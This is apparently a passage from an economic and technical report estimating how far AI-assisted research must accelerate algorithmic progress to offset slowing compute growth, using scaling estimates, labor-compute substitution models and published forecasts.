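Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips, and their largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Ho objects that they infer gains in training runs about 100,000 times larger than their largest experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold. The yearly gain would be 1.75-fold or 2.6-fold (own calculations). In either case, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain. The yearly rate is less sensitive to the exponents than the total is, but it describes progress only up to 2023 and leaves out improvements in training data.

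Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of data directly. They trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year at constant compute (own calculation).

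This suggests that much of algorithmic progress would continue even if compute growth slowed. The figure may be too high for frontier models, since Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. It could instead be too low, because AI companies probably have better methods and data than anyone has published.

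The small gain from better models fits a rough estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which puts improvements to the core learning algorithm at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. But Patel and Han think model research has always helped mainly by making larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or using less memory, rather than by saving compute. Such progress does little for a developer whose runs have stopped growing.

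There is also evidence that scale matters more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They treated mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent algorithms inflate measured progress, but expects the effect to be small in the figures that AI companies use internally. The argument is about a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster while computing hardware stays roughly constant. It also applies to a slowdown in compute growth, but less strongly, because compute still grows.

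The bias is large if researchers measure an algorithm's benefit long after its discovery. In Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, most of the fourfold gain would then come from training runs growing 1,000-fold in the meantime.

But a company that compares this year's methods with last year's has increased its training compute by much less than 1,000-fold. Suppose it trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Davidson describes two ways to calculate the gain from better methods, again with invented numbers.

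The natural way to measure the gain starts from the new model's performance. The company uses the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, which relates compute to performance, to find how much compute those methods would have needed to match it. If they would have needed 10²⁶ operations, the gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that the rumored tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this.

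To remove the effect of larger runs, the company would instead use its 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. This model would be weaker, and the 2025 methods could match it with, say, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The gain at constant compute would therefore be a factor of 2.5.

The natural method overstates progress by 31% in log terms. Measuring more often reduces the error, because compute grows less between measurements. If methods and compute both improve steadily, measuring every four months instead of once a year cuts the error by two-thirds (own calculations). Davidson thinks companies probably measure every few months.

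Gundlach's own experiments offer some support for this. The exponent rose only from 0.089 for the Transformer with older components to 0.093 for the modern one. With that difference, quadrupling compute would increase the modern version's advantage by about 6% (own calculation). Gains from ordinary improvements thus seem to depend little on scale, and most of the dependence on scale seems to come from rare changes such as the switch to Transformers.

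However, the reply is a weaker defence of the published estimates than of the internal ones. Ho and colleagues fitted their models to several years of data, over which compute grew enormously, and assumed that gains do not depend on scale. Davidson's conclusion also follows from the invented numbers. If the 2025 methods needed only 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the smaller 2026 model, the log growth rate at constant compute would be a third of the measured one (own calculation).

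### What would settle it

A company could settle much of the dispute by publishing how well its old and new methods perform at both the old and the new scale, for several pairs of years. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, also argues for publishing such data. The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic are a start, but they would be far more useful if they included each model's training compute.

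Even then, the effect of reinforcement learning would remain unclear. A model has to solve a task at least occasionally before training can reward its successes, so reinforcement learning may barely work on models below a certain size. Forethought thinks the benefits probably depend strongly on scale, but found no clean measurement of this.

Recent models offer a more direct test, because if compute grew slowly while capabilities improved quickly, larger runs cannot have produced most of the gains. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. If compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold, algorithms would account for only 44% of the growth in effective compute, which would contradict his statement. If algorithms improved sixfold, they would account for 56%. If compute grew only 1.7-fold a year,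 the low figure implied by Anthropic's disclosure, algorithms would account for 67% at a threefold rate and 77% at a sixfold rate (own calculations). Kaplan's statement therefore suggests that algorithms improve faster than threefold a year, that compute has grown more slowly than fourfold, or both.

Ho had already noted that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had limited hardware but found algorithms that let it reach frontier performance without frontier compute. These cases are evidence against the idea that algorithmic progress would nearly stop without larger training runs. They are weaker evidence about a long slowdown, because developers may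 still be exploiting methods that earlier growth in compute made worthwhile. AI assistance may also account for some of the recent progress.

Threefold a year is a reasonable baseline for the calculations that follow, with twofold, sixfold and tenfold as alternatives. Twofold is close to the results of the small-scale experiments, sixfold is the benchmark estimate for the most capable models, and tenfold is Ho's guess for all of training. Any of these rates could fall when compute growth slows. In Davidson's example, constant compute would reduce the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency from 1.20 to 0.92. Research would then have to produce gains 1.31 times as fast to restore the old rate, and faster still to offset any of the lost compute (own calculation).

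## The multiplier needed if algorithms alone fill the gap

Let c be the old log growth rate of training compute, h the new, lower one, and a the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency before AI assistance mattered. On the old trend, effective compute grows at c + a. After the slowdown compute contributes only h. If algorithms improve m times as fast as before, they contribute m × a, and effective compute stays on its old trend when

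h + m × a = c + a.

Solving for m gives the required multiplier:

m = 1 + (c − h) / a.

The fraction is the growth lost because compute grows more slowly, divided by the growth that already came from algorithms. If compute growth doesn't slow, the fraction is zero and m is one.

### The central case

Suppose that compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.39-fold a year, as on the flat-spending path, and that algorithms start from threefold a year. Then

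- c = ln 4 = 1.386
- h = ln 1.39 = 0.329
- a = ln 3 = 1.099
- m = 1 + (1.386 − 0.329) / 1.099 = 1.96.

Algorithms have to improve by a factor of 3^1.96, or about 8.6, a year. Simple division gives the same number without logarithms. Effective compute has to keep growing twelvefold a year and compute supplies a factor of 1.39, so algorithms have to supply 12 ÷ 1.39 = 8.6 (own calculations).

A multiplier of 1.96 means that researchers must make 23.5 months of progress, at the old pace, every 12 months. Doubling the pace squares the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, so a multiplier of 1.96 raises that factor from three to nearly nine. If a developer only doubled the factor, from three to six, its multiplier would be 1.63. Its effective compute would grow 8.3-fold a year instead of twelvefold, and after three years would be a third of the trend level (own calculations).

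### Why a faster baseline lowers the answer

When growth in computing power slows from fourfold to 1.39-fold a year, algorithms have to supply an extra factor of 2.88 every year (4 ÷ 1.39), whatever their baseline rate of progress. If the baseline is threefold a year, a gain of that size previously took eleven and a half months, so the pace of progress has to nearly double. If the baseline is ninefold, the same gain took less than six months, so the pace has to rise by only about half.

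The table gives the required multiplier for several baselines. The second-to-last column assumes the milder industry-pace path for compute, and the last column assumes a steeper old trend. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Baseline algorithmic progress per year | Multiplier, compute 4 → 1.39 | Algorithmic progress then needed per year | Multiplier, compute 4 → 2.2 | Multiplier, compute 5 → 1.39 |
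|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.42 | 6.0 | 1.81 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 8.6 | 1.54 | 2.17 |
| 3.5 | 1.84 | 10.1 | 1.48 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 1.59 | 17.3 | 1.33 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 25.9 | 1.27 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 28.8 | 1.26 | 1.56 |

Going down the table, the multiplier falls while the yearly factor rises. The baseline and the target have to come from the same estimate. The central case requires algorithms to improve 8.6-fold a year, and Ho's best guess is that they already improve tenfold, but this doesn't mean the current pace would be enough. If tenfold is the true baseline, effective compute was growing fortyfold a year, not twelvefold, and algorithms would have to improve 29-fold a year to keep up that trend.

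Errors in the baseline matter most when it is low. Lowering the baseline from threefold to twofold raises the required multiplier from 1.96 to 2.52. Reducing the multiplier by about as much would require a baseline of more than tenfold. Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 gives multipliers from 2.52 down to 1.27 (own calculations). The highest multiplier is about twice the lowest, which is a wide range but much narrower than the 25-fold range of baselines.

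Some researchers state the share of progress that comes from algorithms instead of a yearly factor. The formula then becomes

m = 1 + (compute's share ÷ algorithms' share) × (1 − h/c).

In the central case the last bracket is 0.76, because compute loses about three-quarters of its log growth. Redwood Research gives algorithms two-thirds of the weight, which makes the required multiplier 1.38. If compute gets two-thirds instead, as in Epoch AI's older breakdown, the multiplier is 2.52. With fourfold compute growth, these weights imply baseline algorithmic progress of 16-fold and twofold a year, so the two institutes' fractions differ about as much as most of the estimates in the table do. Cotra puts the algorithmic multiplier needed to double overall progress at 2.5 to 3, which implies a weight on algorithms between two-thirds and one-half and a required multiplier between 1.38 and 1.76 (own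 calculations).

### How much the compute figures matter

The price-performance estimate has little effect on the required multiplier. Its two published intervals together span 1.25 to 1.66 a year, and across that range the multiplier falls only from 2.06 to 1.80, with a threefold baseline (own calculation).

Other forecasts of the slowdown give similar results. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If this means that the log growth rate falls by that factor, the multiplier is 1.84 to 1.95 (own calculation). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that the world's total supply of AI compute historically grew 3.4-fold a year, and puts growth at about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage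 of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips.

A developer whose training compute growth slowed from fourfold to 1.25-fold a year would need a multiplier of 2.06. But the forecast gives its totals in gigawatts of power. If the growth rates also refer to power, compute would grow faster than that as chips become more efficient, and the multiplier would be closer to 1.8 (own calculations, the second assuming that chip efficiency improves by a third each year).

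The milder fall in compute growth, to 2.2-fold a year, makes a larger difference. With a threefold baseline for algorithms, it lowers the required multiplier to 1.54, which means algorithms have to improve 5.5-fold a year. A faster old trend would also change the result. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year, a fall to 1.39-fold would require a multiplier of about 2.2.

The old trend could also have been lower than fourfold. The estimate in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* depends on whether the data include two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games. If they are included, the best fit is 3.3-fold annual growth in frontier compute since about 2018, which would lower the multiplier to 1.79. If compute has lately grown only 1.7-fold a year, as Anthropic's disclosure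 might suggest, a multiplier of 1.18 is enough to keep up that slower trend (own calculations).

These calculations vary compute growth while keeping the baseline fixed, but a mistake about one usually implies a mistake about the other. Researchers seldom observe algorithmic progress directly. They observe how fast capabilities improve, subtract what compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues do this with the time horizon:

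a = (log growth of the time horizon ÷ its sensitivity to compute) − c.

Their estimate is about 3.5-fold a year (1.265 in natural-log units), with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold (0.667 to 3.614). Their method has the advantage of counting gains from post-training.

The time horizon has doubled every seven months, and its sensitivity to compute is about 0.454, so effective compute must have grown by about 2.62 a year in log terms, or 13.7-fold. If that total is right, a higher value for compute growth (c) means an equally lower value for algorithmic progress (a), and both changes raise the required multiplier. With fivefold compute growth, algorithms improved 2.7-fold a year and the multiplier is 2.27. With threefold compute growth, they improved 4.6-fold and the multiplier is 1.51. If algorithmic progress were held at threefold a year in both cases, the range would be only 1.70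 to 2.17 (own calculations). Better records of past training compute would therefore narrow the answer more than the table suggests.

On the gradual path, the log growth rate of compute falls by an equal amount each year, so the required multiplier rises by almost 0.2 a year: 1.19 in 2028, then 1.38, 1.58, 1.77 and finally 1.96 in 2032 (own calculation, threefold baseline). AI assistance would have to nearly double the pace of algorithmic research by 2032, but the increase would be spread over five years.

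### What happens without an offset

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year while compute grows 1.39-fold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year instead of twelvefold. In log terms, this is (0.329 + 1.099) ÷ (1.386 + 1.099), or 57% of the old pace, so progress that used to take a year takes almost 21 months.

The shortfall also compounds, leaving effective compute 2.88 times below trend after one year and 24 times below after three. That factor of 24 equals only about 15 months of growth at the earlier rate of twelvefold a year.

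| Path, with no offset | Below trend after three years | Delay | Below trend after five years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | 24-fold | 15 months | 197-fold | 26 months |
| Industry pace | 6-fold | 9 months | 20-fold | 14 months |
| Gradual | 3.6-fold | 6 months | 24-fold | 15 months |

These calculations are my own and use a baseline of threefold algorithmic progress. A faster baseline shortens the delay but doesn't change the shortfall, which depends only on compute. With sixfold algorithmic progress, overall progress on the flat-spending path falls to 67% of the old pace instead of 57%, and the delay after three years is 12 months.

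A fall to 57% of the old pace would stretch the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to about twelve, if the time horizon's sensitivity to compute stays constant. Over three years, the time horizon would then grow eightfold instead of 35-fold (own calculation).

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much slower compute growth would delay particular milestones. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that growth then stays at the 2029–2030 rate. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, for which they found weak evidence, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows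 from two years to seven. All these delays are longer than the basic formula would give because their model also slows algorithmic progress when compute growth slows.

In the central case, every 0.1 added to the algorithmic multiplier restores about 4.4 percentage points of the old pace, so a multiplier of 1.5 would bring progress back to 80% of that pace. If algorithms reach the required multiplier a year after compute growth slows, effective compute grows at the old rate again but stays a factor of 2.88 below trend, or about five months behind. Making up that loss over the following two years would require a multiplier of 2.44 (own calculations).

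If the speedup arrives before the slowdown, capabilities improve faster than the old trend for a while. With a multiplier of 1.96 and compute still growing fourfold, the overall speedup is

1 + (c − h) / (c + a) = 1.43.

When compute growth then falls to 1.39-fold, the overall speedup drops back to one. This threshold is less sensitive to the baseline than the required multiplier is. As baseline algorithmic progress rises from 2.1-fold to tenfold, the threshold falls from 1.50 to 1.29, while the multiplier falls from 2.42 to 1.46 (own calculations).

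### Why the real requirement is probably higher

For given values of c, h and a, the formula gives a lower bound on the multiplier, because it accounts only for how fast algorithms have to improve and assumes that research can continue under the conditions that produced the baseline.

One such condition is that research inputs keep growing as before. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes construction delays that apply most directly to a developer's total stock of compute, so they would limit experiments as well as training. AI assistance would then have to make up for the missing experiments before it could raise algorithmic progress above its old rate.

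The formula also assumes that ideas get harder to find no faster than they did on the old trend. The baseline already includes part of that difficulty, because sustaining it took a growing workforce and growing experiment compute. But researchers who make almost two years of progress per year also use up the easier ideas almost twice as fast. Redwood Research makes the same simplification when it converts labor uplift into faster progress. Its result is for the speed at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns.

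If slower growth in training runs cut the baseline rate of algorithmic progress from, say, threefold to 2.5-fold a year, researchers would have to find improvements 2.35 times as fast as that baseline, instead of 1.96 times, to reach the same 8.6-fold a year (own calculation). *Slowdown After 2028* gives two more reasons why the old rate may be hard to maintain: natural text for training runs out at around the time compute growth slows, and current methods of training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities the models already gained in pretraining.

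In an earlier study of the limits to compute growth, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expected better hardware and more efficient algorithms to keep AI advancing, but thought they were unlikely to fully offset a slowdown in compute growth. If research continues at its old pace (a multiplier of one), any fall in compute growth must slow overall progress, so a full offset requires faster research.

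## What slower growth in experiment compute adds

The central case requires an algorithmic multiplier of 1.96. Experiment compute, the researchers' other main input, also grows more slowly when a developer buys fewer chips, and this affects how much AI must contribute to reach that multiplier.

### From the multiplier to labor uplift

Ryan Greenblatt's formula for Redwood Research has the Cobb-Douglas form:

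research effort = labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Research effort is the pace at which algorithms improve, leaving aside that ideas get harder to find. The calculations below measure research effort and its two inputs, labor and experiment compute, relative to their old trends, so each equals one when it is on trend. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Doubling only labor raises it by 46%, and doubling only compute raises it by 37% (own calculations).

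When the slowdown begins, experiment compute is still on trend, so labor has to supply the whole factor of 1.96:

labor uplift = 1.96^(1/0.55) = 3.4.

At the ends of Redwood Research's plausible range for the labor exponent, 0.7 and 0.3, the required uplift is 2.6 and 9.4 (own calculations).

### The shortage grows every year

An uplift of 3.4 is enough only at the start. If experiment compute used to grow fourfold a year and now grows 1.39-fold, it falls short of the old trend by a factor of 2.88 after one year and 8.3 after two. The developer still has more chips than before, but the old rate of progress depended on rapidly growing inputs.

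After one year, the condition for a full offset is

labor^0.55 × (1/2.88)^0.45 = 1.96,

which requires a labor uplift of about 8. After two years it requires about 19. Each further year multiplies the requirement by 2.88^(0.45/0.55), or 2.4.

| Case | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, labor exponent 0.55 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 19 |
| Flat spending, labor exponent 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
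| Flat spending, labor exponent 0.3 | 9.4 | 111 | 1,300 |
| Flat spending, labor exponent 0.55, experiment compute previously growing threefold | 3.4 | 6.4 | 12 |
| Industry pace, labor exponent 0.55 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

These figures are this report's own calculations and assume a threefold baseline for algorithmic progress. Redwood Research trusts its formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold, so the two largest numbers, including the uplift of 1,300, show only that a full offset is out of reach. The table includes the fourth row because experiment compute may have grown more slowly than training compute. Kwa, for example, assumes that compute triples each year, which by itself raises research effort about 1.6-fold.

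On the gradual path, the required uplift is only 1.6 at the end of 2028 and 3.0 a year later. It reaches 46 by the end of 2032, because compute is then 1/24 of its trend level (own calculations). A gradual slowdown therefore gives AI several more years to improve, but the required uplift still becomes large.

The table assumes that the workforce keeps growing as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. A company with a flat budget would probably hire more slowly, so AI would also have to do the work of the people the company didn't hire.

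AI labor also runs on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The simple formula ignores that a developer short of chips may have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of their experiments.

### Why published thresholds differ

Several groups have estimated the labor uplift that would double the pace of progress while compute keeps growing. Their estimates range from 3.5 to about 40.

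Kwa's figure of 3.5 and Redwood Research's figure of 5.3 use the same exponents but different targets. Kwa calculates what it takes to double the speed of algorithmic research, and 3.5^0.55 is 2. Redwood Research calculates what it takes to double the speed of AI progress as a whole. Because it gives algorithms two-thirds of the weight, algorithmic research must go 2.5 times as fast, and 5.3^0.55 is 2.5.

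The third figure, about 8, is Redwood Research's understanding of what the *AI Futures Model* (2025) implies. The AI Futures Project, which built the model, forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Experiment compute is a more serious constraint in its model, so automating more of the coding helps less and less as the developer runs short of compute for experiments.

Anthropic's figure is much higher. In April 2026, the company reported a survey-based productivity uplift of about four for Mythos Preview and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40. It did not publish the calculation. Redwood Research strongly doubts the figure if it refers to labor uplift as defined here, but suspects that the survey may have measured something vaguer. In that case, a survey result of 40 might correspond to a much smaller labor uplift.

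If the last two figures do refer to labor uplift, one can calculate the labor exponent each implies using Redwood Research's two-thirds weight on algorithms.

| Source | Uplift that doubles progress | Progress counted | Implied labor exponent | Uplift needed at the start of the central case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | Algorithms only | 0.55 | 3.4 |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | Overall | 0.55 | 3.4 |
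| AI Futures Project | 8 | Overall | 0.44 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 | Overall | 0.25 | 15 |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations. The implied labor exponent also depends on the weight given to algorithms. If algorithms accounted for only a third of progress, Anthropic's figure would imply an exponent of 0.38 instead of 0.25. So part of the disagreement may be about how much of past progress came from larger training runs, rather than how well research goes when compute is scarce.

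### When labor cannot replace compute

In the Cobb-Douglas form, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. That is hard to believe when researchers can run almost no experiments. Economists often use a more general form with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

research effort = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The coefficients of one half give both inputs equal shares. The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and as ρ approaches zero the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. As ρ falls further below zero, the scarcer input limits the result more.

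With ρ = −1 and compute on trend, the formula simplifies to

research effort = 2 / (1 + 1/labor).

Tripling labor raises research effort to 1.5, and multiplying labor by nine raises it to 1.8. Even unlimited labor would raise it only to 2. Because the required 1.96 is just below this ceiling, reaching it takes about 50 times as much labor. A year into the flat-spending path, compute is 2.88 times below trend and the ceiling has fallen to 0.69, so even unlimited labor could not keep algorithms improving at their old pace.

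| Substitution parameter ρ | Ceiling with compute on trend | Uplift needed at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | none | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | none | 3.9 | 11 | 32 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 4.3 | 28 | 1,900 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | impossible | impossible |
| −1 | 2 | about 50 | impossible | impossible |

The ceilings for negative ρ come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the required uplifts are this report's calculations for the flat-spending path with a threefold baseline. Except at ρ = −1, the choice of ρ makes little difference at the start, but after a year it determines whether a full offset is possible.

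Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. Forethought gives a range of about −1.2 to −0.15, and −0.4 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. At −0.4, the ceiling is about six if compute stays on trend and 1.97 after a year of flat spending, so fully offsetting the flat spending would take practically unlimited labor (own calculation).

Forethought gives several reasons to expect weaker limits in AI research. The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and a large AI uplift would change it far more. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize production around the more plentiful input. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely.

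Past growth in compute and research labor is another argument against a very low ρ. By a rough estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million since 2012, and research labor by a factor of a few thousand. If ρ were −1 and the two inputs were in balance today, extra researchers would have been almost useless for most of that period. It would also be an odd coincidence for the inputs to come into balance just now. But this argument counts raw operations. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, compute for experiments has not become nearly so plentiful.

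### What AI companies' choices reveal

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how easily compute can replace labor in AI research. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labor, but the ratio should hardly have changed if the two have to be used together.

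A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution is therefore 2.58, and since it equals 1/(1 − ρ), ρ is 0.61. An elasticity above one means that labor and compute replace each other easily, which is the optimistic case in the first row of the table. But this estimate can't hold in extreme cases, because with ρ = 0.61 an uplift of about six would make up for running no experiments at all (own calculation).

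Whitfill and Wu then assumed that the important input is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. They measured this as research compute divided by training compute, which meant adding training compute to the regression. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

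The two estimates still conflicted in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. Using only DeepMind, whose wage data were the best, gave 2.30 and −0.01. Using only years from 2020 gave 1.49 and −0.77. They call all the results qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from above one to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), which is close to Cobb-Douglas. With equal shares, that value would put the ceiling at more than 300 (own calculation).

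The weakest point is the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression, and the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

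Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong split does no harm if the real split stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The choice of version also affects the growing shortage calculated above. If research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, and training runs and experiment compute slow down equally, a developer can still run as many of these experiments as before, so the required uplift would not rise from 3.4 to 8 and 19. But if labor can't replace these experiments, as the second estimate suggests, research can't reach a multiplier of 1.96 at all.

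Spending is also evidence about the exponents. A company that minimizes costs shifts money between researchers and compute until an extra dollar spent on either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its exponent, or the exponent's local equivalent outside the Cobb-Douglas form. They cite an estimate that researcher pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill likewise use a compute share of about two-thirds.

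A labor exponent of one-third would raise the required uplift to 7.5 at the start and 62 after one year (own calculations). This is probably too pessimistic. Companies pay for additional people, but labor uplift measures faster work, which avoids the duplicated effort of a larger staff. The exponent for speed should therefore be higher than the share of pay.

### What researchers expect

The AI Futures Project used interviews and surveys to set its parameters. It assumes that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold. This implies a compute exponent of 0.40 (own calculation), slightly below Redwood Research's 0.45. Its model also limits how much extra coding labor can achieve, in one version to about 15 times the current research effort. The project is very uncertain about this ceiling, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201.

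Forethought also describes a survey in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was sixfold. With equal shares and the manufacturing value of ρ, even unlimited labor would speed up progress by slightly less than that. The answers are guesses, but they suggest that more skilled researchers could get much more out of the same chips.

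In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five researchers considered a more extreme case, with about 900 times as much research labor. They expected progress to be between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. In the CES formula with equal shares, these answers imply a ρ between about −1 and −0.07 (own calculation), which ranges from a hard limit at twofold to nearly Cobb-Douglas.

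### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

The main reply to the compute objection is that researchers would change how they work if chips became scarce. They could test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising runs early and catch bugs before they waste a run. They could also shift toward work that needs little compute, such as improving the software tools around a finished model. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out this last shift, and one of the project's forecasters cites the omission as a reason to expect somewhat faster progress than the model predicts.

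Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments on models of a given capability. If they halve it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. In a full offset, algorithmic gains exactly replace the lost compute growth, so the number of such experiments would stay on its old trend. This partly counteracts the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It would not help if researchers need experiments of near-frontier size, because better algorithms don't change how many of those the chips can run.

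Forethought doubts that researchers need near-frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are less sure, and call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, but such runs may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

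*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much compute better-chosen experiments can save. Jaffe and Sherburn gave human experts and AI models eight research tasks, such as selecting training data, with 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. The participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The paper then compares how much compute each model needed to match the best human attempt on a task, or how much less the human needed.

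The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If that gain carried over to frontier research, it would offset about nine and a half months of the growing shortage on the flat-spending path (own calculation). The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, much faster than the shortage would grow. These efficiency gains are evidence that better judgment can replace some compute, but they do not add to labor uplift, which already includes everything AI does for researchers.

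Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking saves compute. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, and the total cost rose by 53%. This is close to a direct test of replacing compute with labor, but the interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain.

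Frontier research is harder than these tasks, which used a single chip and came with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models also didn't have to choose which problems to work on, and none of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

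In another experiment, extra computing power did not help. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects by OpenAI's Codex agent on H100 chips instead of slower A6000s. The average review score of the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that poor experiment design limited the papers' quality. This is weak evidence of how a leading developer would cope with fewer chips, because its researchers design experiments much better than that agent did.

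A company could measure substitution between labor and compute far more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but expect it to be expensive. As alternatives, they suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

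## Why a one-time speedup is not enough

The labor uplifts calculated so far rise each year only because experiment compute falls further behind its old trend. They rise much faster when the calculation also accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

### The Jones model

The usual way to describe this is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI research, it reads

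growth rate of A = k × (research effort)^λ ÷ A^β,

where A is algorithmic efficiency, research effort combines labor and experiment compute as before, and k is a constant. A λ below one means that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and data.

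If λ and β are both one, a field whose algorithms have become twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same yearly rate. With constant effort, progress continues but slows.

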